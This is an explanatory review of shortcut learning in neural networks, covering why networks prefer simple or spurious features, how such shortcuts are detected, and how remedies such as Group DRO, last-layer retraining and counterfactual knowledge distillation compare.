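When two rules fit the training data equally well, a neural network's architecture may exclude one of them, as a convolutional network would have excluded location in the stars-and-moons task. The input may also make one feature easier to extract than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease a feature's availability and reports that models can rely on a more available feature even when another predicts the label better. In its image experiments, the background's size, color and fineness of detail all affected how readily models used it as a shortcut.

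The loss can also favor one rule over another when both classify every training example correctly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalizes low confidence as well as wrong answers, so it continues to fall after every answer is right. In a linear model, this pushes training toward the boundary with the largest margin, or widest gap between the two classes. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies a task with a stable feature that always predicts the label and a shortcut that usually does but has larger numerical values. The trained model used the shortcut wherever it worked and overfitted to the remaining examples, although the stable feature would have classified them all correctly. Its training loss was around one billionth, so the optimizer had not got stuck.

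### Simplicity bias

Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them. Many researchers think this tendency, called simplicity bias, is one reason large networks generalize instead of memorizing. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) tests how far the bias goes, using datasets built so that the simplicity of each feature is known exactly.

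Each synthetic example is a list of 50 numbers. In one dataset, the first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers also determines the class perfectly, but the classes alternate in five bands along it, so separating them takes four cuts. A network could therefore use any of the 50 numbers, or all of them together.

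To find out which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled some features' values among the examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once left both accuracy and confidence essentially unchanged. This held for three types of network, and one type still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

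The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck, and trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. All four classified the pairs by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

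In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was still always right. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced them to chance. They got 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples right, apparently by memorizing most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a rule without exceptions. The networks therefore relied on the simple feature even though a complex one would have made them more accurate on new examples.

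These results don't fit easily with the margin explanation. A boundary that used all 50 features would have had a much wider margin, but the networks learned the simple one. The margin explanation comes from linear models, so it may not apply to networks that can also learn complicated boundaries. Shah and colleagues' claim that shortcuts in real data are usually the simple features is also a hypothesis. It fits shortcuts such as a copyright tag or a blue border, but their datasets cannot confirm it.

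### Why the simple feature comes first

Recent theory explains part of this by the speed at which a network learns each feature. In a simplified model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the network learns the shortcut faster whenever

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and of the intended feature in the input, and α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut matches the label. If α is 95%, the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger. From the first step, the loss then falls on the examples that fit the shortcut and rises on the exceptions.

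LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the whole course of training in a small network. Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The intended rule is "exclusive or", meaning that the label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, and neither number alone predicts it. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

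The proof divides training into two main phases. At first, both features grow by similar proportions at each step, but the shortcut also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, so it soon dominates. In the second phase, the network already classifies most examples correctly with high confidence, and those examples contribute little to further learning. The shortcut now grows more slowly, and the intended feature hardly grows at all. If λ is close enough to zero, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that don't. This takes roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent.

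With more exceptions, the network can still learn the intended rule. In simulations with 100 numbers per input, some units learned it after about 500 steps if λ was large enough, but a separate group of units kept the shortcut.

An idealized version of the calculation, for a single unit, gives a sense of how long this takes. The shortcut's influence levels off at ln((1 − λ)/λ), which for λ = 5% is 2.94, the same log-odds weight as in the example of the two features. The intended feature then grows at a rate of

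2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

That comes to 0.28 when the shortcut is right 95% of the time, 0.09 at 99% and 0.014 at 99.9%. A shortcut that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore delay the intended rule about twenty times as long as one that is right 95% of the time, because the network makes so few mistakes from which it could learn anything else. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole network, and the network they study has only two layers, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions for real models.

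### Many models from one procedure

Simplicity bias would push every network in the same direction, but the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, can also determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues use this to recognize underspecification. If a failure is structural, models trained identically apart from these random choices should share it, so differences between the models suggest that more than one rule fits the data. Agreement between models doesn't show that only one rule fits, since Shah and colleagues' networks consistently learned the same rule even though another was available.

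The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of ImageNet's test images but on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in varied settings and positions.

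However, the copies averaged only 19.7% accuracy on the pixelated images. The ordinary test did leave their behavior partly undetermined, since the random seed accounts for a difference of a few points, but every copy lost most of its accuracy.

A test with BERT, the language model from the inference studies, is closer to shortcut learning because it measured how much models relied on a specific cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then gave them sentences in which the grammar settles the answer, but a model might instead guess from the pronoun's gender and the person's profession. They correlated each model's associations between gender and profession with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged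 from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with almost the same score relied on gender stereotypes to quite different degrees.

The best-known demonstration uses HANS, the test built to expose word-overlap shortcuts in language inference. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

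Their scores on MultiNLI were between 83.6% and 84.8%, and all 100 copies gave the right answer to 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples. These are their scores on the HANS examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow:

| Kind of HANS example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five kinds | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – phrase such as "behind the manager" added | 4% | 41% | 76% |
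| – passive sentence, roles confused | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The single copy of BERT in the original HANS study got every swapped sentence wrong, as did the worst of these 100 copies. On average, the copies got about a fifth of them right. Researchers who train only one model can easily mistake a failure due to chance for a property of the model's design.

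The large differences among the 100 copies occurred in only one of the six categories of HANS. All the copies did badly on the subsequence and constituent examples, and even the best copy on lexical overlap was only slightly better than chance. The training data did not determine how much a copy would rely on word overlap, but none of the copies learned to do without the shortcuts.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the training loss has many low points that are equally easy to reach, and that small chance differences determine which one a copy reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the copies that did better on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, with higher loss between them.

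### The intended feature is often there too

A network can rely on a shortcut and still have learned the intended feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a land bird or a water bird, and the background matches the bird's type in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images.

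In one version, the researchers made the background match the bird in every training image. The trained network's accuracy was 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, its accuracy was 94%, about the same as for a network trained on birds without any background. The network could recognize the birds, but a misleading background often led it to the wrong answer.

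The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, much like the weighted votes in the 85/95 example. This suggests a cheap correction. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set of examples in which each group was equally common. The earlier layers stayed as they were, so the new layer could only reweight features that the network already computed. The table gives the results for Waterbirds and three other datasets:

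| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair in portraits (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

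The average in the last column weights each group by its share of the training data. It fell in all four tasks, as one would expect where the shortcut predicted the training labels well.

The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned features of birds. The researchers therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed an easy digit, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the shortcut matched every training label, the networks scored 0% in their worst group. A new last layer could still recover the harder digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but it was much less accurate for cars and trucks. When the shortcut matched only 99% of the labels, a new last layer could recover the vehicles too. A network seems to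 lose the intended feature only when the shortcut is both perfect and far simpler.

The fault is not always confined to the last layer, though. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier parts of vision networks did most to encode the shortcut, while later parts tended to lose the intended feature, and that no single layer was responsible. The method also requires someone to know the shortcut and label which examples contain it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that such labels are rarely available in practice. (How this compares with other remedies is a separate question.)

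### Do pretraining and scale weaken the preference?

Pretraining can help when it has already taught the network the intended feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks had to tell dogs from cats, but the animals' color also predicted the label. A network that started from random weights relied on color, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. However, ImageNet includes many labeled dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already been trained to distinguish them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) also found that networks without pretraining were not competitive on Waterbirds, but the gap was much smaller when the task was to classify hair color.

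*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) concludes that pretraining helps language models because they generalize better from the rare training examples that contradict the shortcut. Larger models and more pretraining data help further. But the models did not extend what they learned to patterns with no such examples. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) reaches the compatible conclusion that pretraining helps a model extrapolate but cannot correct a bias in the fine-tuning dataset.

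The evidence on whether larger models rely less on shortcuts is mixed. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that larger image models with more pretraining data were more robust. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger models did worse on the minority groups when training gave those groups extra weight, and that models of every size did badly without that weighting. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reported that the preference for simple solutions grows with size, but it studied models that forecast sequences of numbers, where a simple continuation is often right. None of these studies tested models comparable to the largest language models of 2026.

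The amount of training data has a clearer role, at least in theory. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule p has a total cost of

L(p) + N × (average bits needed per label when using p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule itself and N is the number of training examples. Suppose that the intended rule takes 10,000 bits more to write down than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit on every label. It becomes the cheaper choice only after 100,000 examples.

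Adding still more data can then make things worse, because it justifies more complicated rules. The researchers tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that carried a color and a small watermark. The color was an easy shortcut. The watermarks were more informative, but a network had to memorize many patterns to use them. The researchers reported that networks moved from one kind of feature to the next in the order the formula predicts.

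The formula also shows when more data of the same kind would not help. If two rules both fit perfectly, neither needs extra bits per label, so the shorter rule has the lower total bit count for every N. In the 85/95 example, the intended feature alone needs 0.61 bits per label and the accidental one needs 0.29, so each new example widens the shortcut's advantage.

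## How can a shortcut be found and removed, and what does each method miss?

A model that relies on a shortcut passes any test that resembles its training data, so finding the shortcut requires changing the test or examining the model itself. These methods support different conclusions, and people often conclude more than the method they used can show.

### Removing part of the input

In the best-known test of this kind, a classifier predicted most of SNLI's labels correctly from the hypothesis alone. This result doesn't show that a model given both sentences ignores the premise.

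In *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger (2022) tested whether these models ignore context. They edited premises to make a test of 600 examples and found that a successor to BERT could still take the new premises into account, despite being trained on data full of artifacts.

Shi Feng, Eric Wallace and Jordan Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset may contain shortcuts even when a model fails without part of the input. For example, every premise and hypothesis could carry a random mark, A or B, with the label "entailment" exactly when the marks match. A model that sees only one sentence would have to guess, but a model that sees both could get every answer right by comparing the marks. Word overlap, the cue that HANS tests for, also can't be detected from the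 hypothesis alone. Feng and colleagues found further cases in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model solved 15% of the examples previously counted as hard when they gave it a few trivial patterns from the premise.

Likewise, the 71% score of the BERT given argument warrants alone showed only that the cues were enough to reach that score. The balanced test set showed that a BERT trained on whole arguments had learned little besides those cues.

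### Testing on data from elsewhere

A model that does worse on outside data may have relied on a shortcut, but the new data may also be harder or use a different definition of the label, as with the chest X-rays. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, removed this ambiguity by making the outside data themselves. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of them. In one version of the collection, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three:

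| Watermark in training | AUC, watermark on mostly dogs | AUC, watermark on half of each | AUC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark, since their score fell when it stopped predicting the animal. But the size of the fall depended on the outside data. They lost 0.133 when the watermark was random and only 0.060 when it was absent, so a tester using only images without watermarks would have seen less than half of the problem. If the outside photographers had also preferred to watermark dogs, the test would not have revealed the shortcut at all. Similarly, the COVID-19 classifiers could still use the patient's position as a clue to the diagnosis at new hospitals.

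### Changing one feature

Counterfactual edits provide the strongest evidence about a particular model. When pasting a tag onto the Ferrari picture changed the classifier's answer to "horse", nothing else in the picture had changed, so the tag must have caused the new answer. The experimenter must also check that the classifier isn't simply reacting to a strange patch. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping random patches of the same size as their X-ray markers.

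An edit can only test a feature that somebody thought of editing. Nobody thought of the blue padding around the aeroplanes until a computer grouped the attribution maps. Programs called counterfactual explainers automate part of the search for features to edit by looking for a small, realistic change to a picture that changes the classifier's answer.

Delzer and Bender use the explainer Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). SCE trains a copy of the classifier whose gradient varies more smoothly. It then follows the copy's gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels most increases the score for the other label. An image generator pulls each step back toward realistic pictures. Without the generator, the search would tend to produce an adversarial example, from which a person would learn little. SCE also tries to change one feature at a time, and it blocks changes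 it has already found so that repeated searches find different features.

In one test of SCE, a network had to recognize smiles in photographs where smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. SCE searched for edits that would change the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". It altered the mouth in one photograph but only made the watermark bolder in another. The second edit reveals the shortcut even to someone who hadn't suspected the watermark. That person still has to compare the original and edited pictures and see that the expression is the same, which is easy with smiles but much harder with microscope images. And if the search finds no suspicious edit, it may have missed one.

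### What attribution maps can show

Attribution maps score every pixel, so testers don't seem to need to guess where to look. The maps are useful for suggesting possible shortcuts but poor at confirming them.

Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image for a map to highlight. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that maps can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position, or to the colors of the whole picture, and cannot highlight something that is absent.

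*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) used models that demonstrably relied on planted artifacts to test whether attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal an artifact to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the artifact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artifact it did not use.

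Clark and colleagues used their cat and dog photographs to find out what the maps respond to instead. They tested five attribution methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the settings from the horse study. They made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. They then divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average for the whole picture.

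This ratio was about 1 for test pictures without a watermark and about 2 for those with one, whether the network had learned to use the watermark, had trained on random watermarks or had never seen one. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on informative or random watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures. In these tests, a highlighted watermark was therefore weak evidence that the network had used it.

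How brightness was stored also affected the maps. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale reversed, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright. The pictures looked the same, and the new networks classified them about as well. But with one version of LRP and one other method, adding the watermark lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The LRP formula may explain this. In the first layer, a pixel's contribution is its stored value multiplied by a weight, so a pixel stored as 0 gets no share of the score, even if changing it would greatly change the network's output.

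Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's salience, such as its brightness or sharp edges, affects these maps far more than its usefulness for the task. The evidence is good for the networks they tested, but part of it has another possible explanation. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without watermarks, yet the AUC of those networks fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the pictures had one. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show that the output depends on it, even though the network had not learned a shortcut.

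The networks trained on random watermarks are a better test. Their scores were nearly the same with and without watermarks, yet their maps looked much like those of the networks that used the shortcut. Even these networks might process the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, which would be a legitimate use. The experiment also covers only one kind of network, with every method at its default settings.

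The horse tag finding withstands this criticism because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the tag out and pasted it elsewhere. Their map alone would have been weak evidence, since these methods tend to highlight a feature like a line of text in a corner whether or not the model uses it.

### What a remedy has to add

Suppose that a developer has found a shortcut. Training again on the same examples won't help, because the shortcut fits their labels as well as the intended rule does, or better. Every remedy therefore adds information that the labels lack, and the remedies differ in what they ask for and what they do with it:

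| Remedy | What somebody has to supply | What the training then controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Marks on the irrelevant part of each input | Sensitivity to that part |
| Concept penalty or projection | Examples labeled as having the cue or not | Use of a direction inside the network |
| Group-robust training | A group label for every example | Error in the worst group |
| Product of experts | A weak model that has learned the shortcut | How much each example counts |
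| Counterfactual training data | Judgments about generated examples | Answers to new combinations of features |

### Penalizing the wrong reason

Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed the most direct of these remedies in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Someone marks the parts of each training input that should not matter, and the model pays a penalty for being sensitive to them. The loss is

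L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where y_nk is 1 if example n has label k and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability that the model gives to that label. It gets smaller as the model gives the correct label a higher probability, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

The second term is new. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked pixel d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the sum of the model's log-probabilities would change if that pixel changed slightly. Squaring it penalizes sensitivity in either direction, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term keeps the model's adjustable numbers θ small, a common precaution against overfitting.

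For the horse pictures, someone would mark the corner with the tag. If two classifiers gave identical answers to every training picture but only one reacted to the tag, the penalty could give them different losses. The penalty thus constrains what the model relies on to reach its answers.

However, the penalty uses a derivative, which only describes the effect of tiny changes, and adding or removing a tag is a large change. A network's output could barely vary around inputs with the tag or around inputs without it, yet differ greatly between the two. The penalty would then be close to zero even though the tag determined the answer.

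The marks also have to come from someone who already knows which inputs are irrelevant. For cases where nobody knows, Ross and colleagues trained a series of models, penalizing each one for relying on the inputs that earlier ones had used. An expert could then choose the model that relied on the most sensible inputs.

Marking pixels doesn't help if the shortcut is the color of the whole image or the size of an object. A method named RR-ClArC (for "Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation") therefore applies the penalty inside the network. As Delzer and Bender explain, it represents the shortcut as a direction v among the activations a of some layer:

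v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where q is 1 for examples with the cue and 0 for those without. All the examples must have the same label, since otherwise v would partly point toward the intended feature. The network then trains on

L = cross-entropy + λ (∇_a[m · f(a)] · v)²

where f is the rest of the network after that layer and m is a set of weights for the classes. The second term grows when a small step along v would change the output. A cheaper relative, P-ClArC, adds a step to the network that moves every example to the same position along v. Later layers then can't use the cue, but they also lose any part of the intended feature that lies in the same direction.

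Methods like these assume that the chosen internal quantity reflects how the model uses the shortcut. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, provides a case in which it didn't. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with planted shortcuts, and found one direction in each layer that predicted the label and another that predicted the shortcut. The training penalized the overlap between them, measured by

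|cos(v_label, v_shortcut)|

which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

When Llama was trained on film reviews whose capitalization matched their sentiment in 99% of examples, its accuracy on reviews without this shortcut was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% when it was trained without the shortcut. The penalty helped substantially with capitalization and with word overlap. It did little for a shortcut based on a speaker's name placed before the text, because the two directions in that case were already almost at right angles, which left the penalty almost nothing to reduce.

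### Getting every group right

Group-robust training takes a different approach and does not look inside the model. The developer divides the training examples into groups by label and cue. In the task of recognizing blond hair, where gender was the shortcut, there would be four groups: blond women, blond men, and women and men with other hair colors. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, to which a small group such as blond men contributes little. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

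min_f max_g R_g(f)

where R_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. In practice, the procedure (Group DRO) updates the model on all groups at once but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high.

This method can fail when a large network memorizes the few blond men in the training set. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, but the network still uses gender to classify new pictures. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues strongly restricted the size of the network's adjustable numbers and stopped training early. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With groups of 392 and 8 examples, this term is seven times as large for the smaller group.

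This remedy constrains the model's behavior over more cases, rather than the reasons for its predictions as the gradient penalty does. The model can still use gender if it performs well in all four groups. That is often enough, since a model that relied mainly on gender would fail in one of them. But the requirement covers only the groups that somebody defined, so it would miss a second shortcut that works equally well in all four.

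### Discounting the easy examples

In text, the developer may know roughly what a shortcut looks like without being able to label every example that contains it. Product-of-experts training uses a weak model instead, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, which has little to learn except the shortcut. Christopher Clark, Mark Yatskar and Luke Zettlemoyer (2019) used the technique in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. During training, it multiplies the probabilities of the two models and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

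p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_weak(label)

Only the main model learns from the combined answer, and developers discard the weak one afterward.

Suppose that the hypothesis contains "nobody", that the weak model gives "contradiction" a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each, and that the main model still gives all three labels equal probability. The combined probabilities are then the same as the weak model's. If "contradiction" is right, the gradient on the main model's score for that label has size 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, compared with 0.67 if the main model were training alone. If "neutral" is right, the gradient on the score for "neutral" has size 0.95. The main model therefore learns much more from an example that the shortcut gets wrong than from one it gets right.

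Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried a simpler version on SNLI, which gives each example a weight of about

1 / (weak model's confidence)^1.5

Accuracy hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the main model's agreement with the weak one fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is modest evidence that the main model relied less on the shortcut, because even a perfect model would agree with the weak one whenever the weak one was right, and the paper gives two different figures for how often it was right (57.7% and 45.8%). The formula also ignores whether the weak model's answer is correct, so it reduces the weight of examples on which the weak model is confidently wrong, even though these are the best evidence against the shortcut.

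Either version works only if the weak model captures the shortcut being removed. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect word overlap between premise and hypothesis, so it can't identify the examples that can be solved with that cue. The method also discounts some examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

### Making the missing examples

If the data contain hardly any pictures of blond men, another option is to generate some. Bender and colleagues developed Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which does this with a counterfactual explainer called SCE. SCE alters each picture until a biased classifier, the "student", changes its answer. A "teacher", which can be a person, then decides whether the correct label has changed too.

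Suppose that SCE makes the watermark bolder on a serious face and the student now answers "smiling". The teacher sees that the person is still serious, so the method adds the picture to the training data with its original label. This gives the student an example of a serious face with a bold watermark. If SCE had turned up the corners of the mouth instead, the teacher would have agreed that the person was smiling, and the method would have discarded the picture. Once the method has gone through the whole collection, the student trains again on the enlarged set.

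Bender and colleagues report that CFKD remained effective on two of their datasets even when the shortcut matched the label perfectly in the training data and the rare groups were empty. Janizek had said that existing techniques fail in this situation. CFKD gets around the problem by taking the missing information from the teacher. For the COVID-19 X-rays, the teacher would need to judge whether an artificial X-ray still showed the disease.

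The method depends as much on the explainer as on the teacher's judgments. In a test with simple images of squares, a human teacher improved the student, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing. When the researchers replaced the explainer, SCE, with an earlier one, ACE, the student's accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%, compared with 94.5% with SCE. On microscope images of tissue, two other explainers made the student worse.

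CFKD's gain was smaller when the student started from a pretrained model. On the tissue images, CFKD raised a network trained from scratch from 55.3% to 78.7%, but a classifier built on the foundation model UNI only from 70.6% to 75.2%. CFKD also improved students trained on data without a planted shortcut, which Bender and colleagues take as a sign that it corrected other, unidentified shortcuts. But the teacher in most of their experiments was another network trained on more data, so some of the improvement may be ordinary knowledge transfer between the networks.

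### A comparison with very little data

Papers that propose a remedy usually test it where the rare groups contain hundreds of examples. Delzer and Bender compared five remedies under much worse conditions, which they consider closer to medical practice. They used five image collections:

| Collection | Task | Intended feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background |
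| Smiling | Smiling or not | Expression | Boldness of a watermark |
| Blond | Blond or not | Hair color | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or breast cancer | Appearance of the cells | Color typical of the hospital |
| Follicles | Early or growing follicle in a rat ovary | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

The first four came in two versions with 1,000 pictures each, 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop). In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half of one class's pictures and 2% of the other's. Each rare group contained eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The Follicles collection, with 1,507 pictures, already had a natural shortcut, so the researchers used it unchanged.

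They trained one network on each dataset and then tried to repair it. The network trained on the symmetric squares had an ordinary validation accuracy of 97.5%, but only 51.1% when all four groups counted equally, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The table shows this group-averaged accuracy, in percent, on new pictures. Every method that needed to know which pictures contained the cue received the correct labels. The last row is the simple average of the nine results.

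| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
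| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets. On the asymmetric tissue images it brought no overall improvement, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated images but could not tell what was wrong with them, because they had no way of knowing what a correct one should look like.

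The ranking also depends on the metric. If only worst-group accuracy counts, CFKD comes first on four datasets instead of six. On the symmetric tissue images, it had a higher average than Group DRO but a lower worst-group accuracy (45.9% against 53.9%), so a hospital might well prefer Group DRO there.

The test conditions put two of the methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining works best with examples that the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training pictures, usually 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost nothing to learn from them. On Follicles, where last-layer retraining had 93 pictures per group, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already fitted its data.

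The study is also less independent than "reproducibility" in its title suggests. Both authors helped develop CFKD. The method's scores on the four symmetric datasets and Follicles match those in the 2025 paper to the decimal, so they don't seem to come from a new attempt. The results for last-layer retraining did change between the two papers, by more than nine points on Follicles.

### When the groups are unlabeled or rare

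Developers seldom know which of their pictures contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The labels were almost perfect for the squares, but on the symmetric smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 pictures in one of the rare groups and only six belonged there. It produced no usable labels for blond hair.

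Getting even this far took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave good groups, so the researchers plotted the maps and drew the group boundaries by hand. They also knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated their results. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that covered part of a few pictures, and in the hair pictures it grouped faces by background color. Both may have been real shortcuts that arose by chance, but nobody had labels to check this.

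These are the averages for the five datasets where SpRAy did work:

| Source of the labels | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 79.1 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| SpRAy | 75.8 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 65.7 |

The uncorrected networks averaged 63.7 on the same datasets, so the methods still helped. But results on individual datasets were erratic. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC improved from 79.6 to 86.8 on the symmetric squares, even though those labels could not have been better than the ones they replaced. On Follicles, it fell from 79.8 to 68.8, below the uncorrected network.

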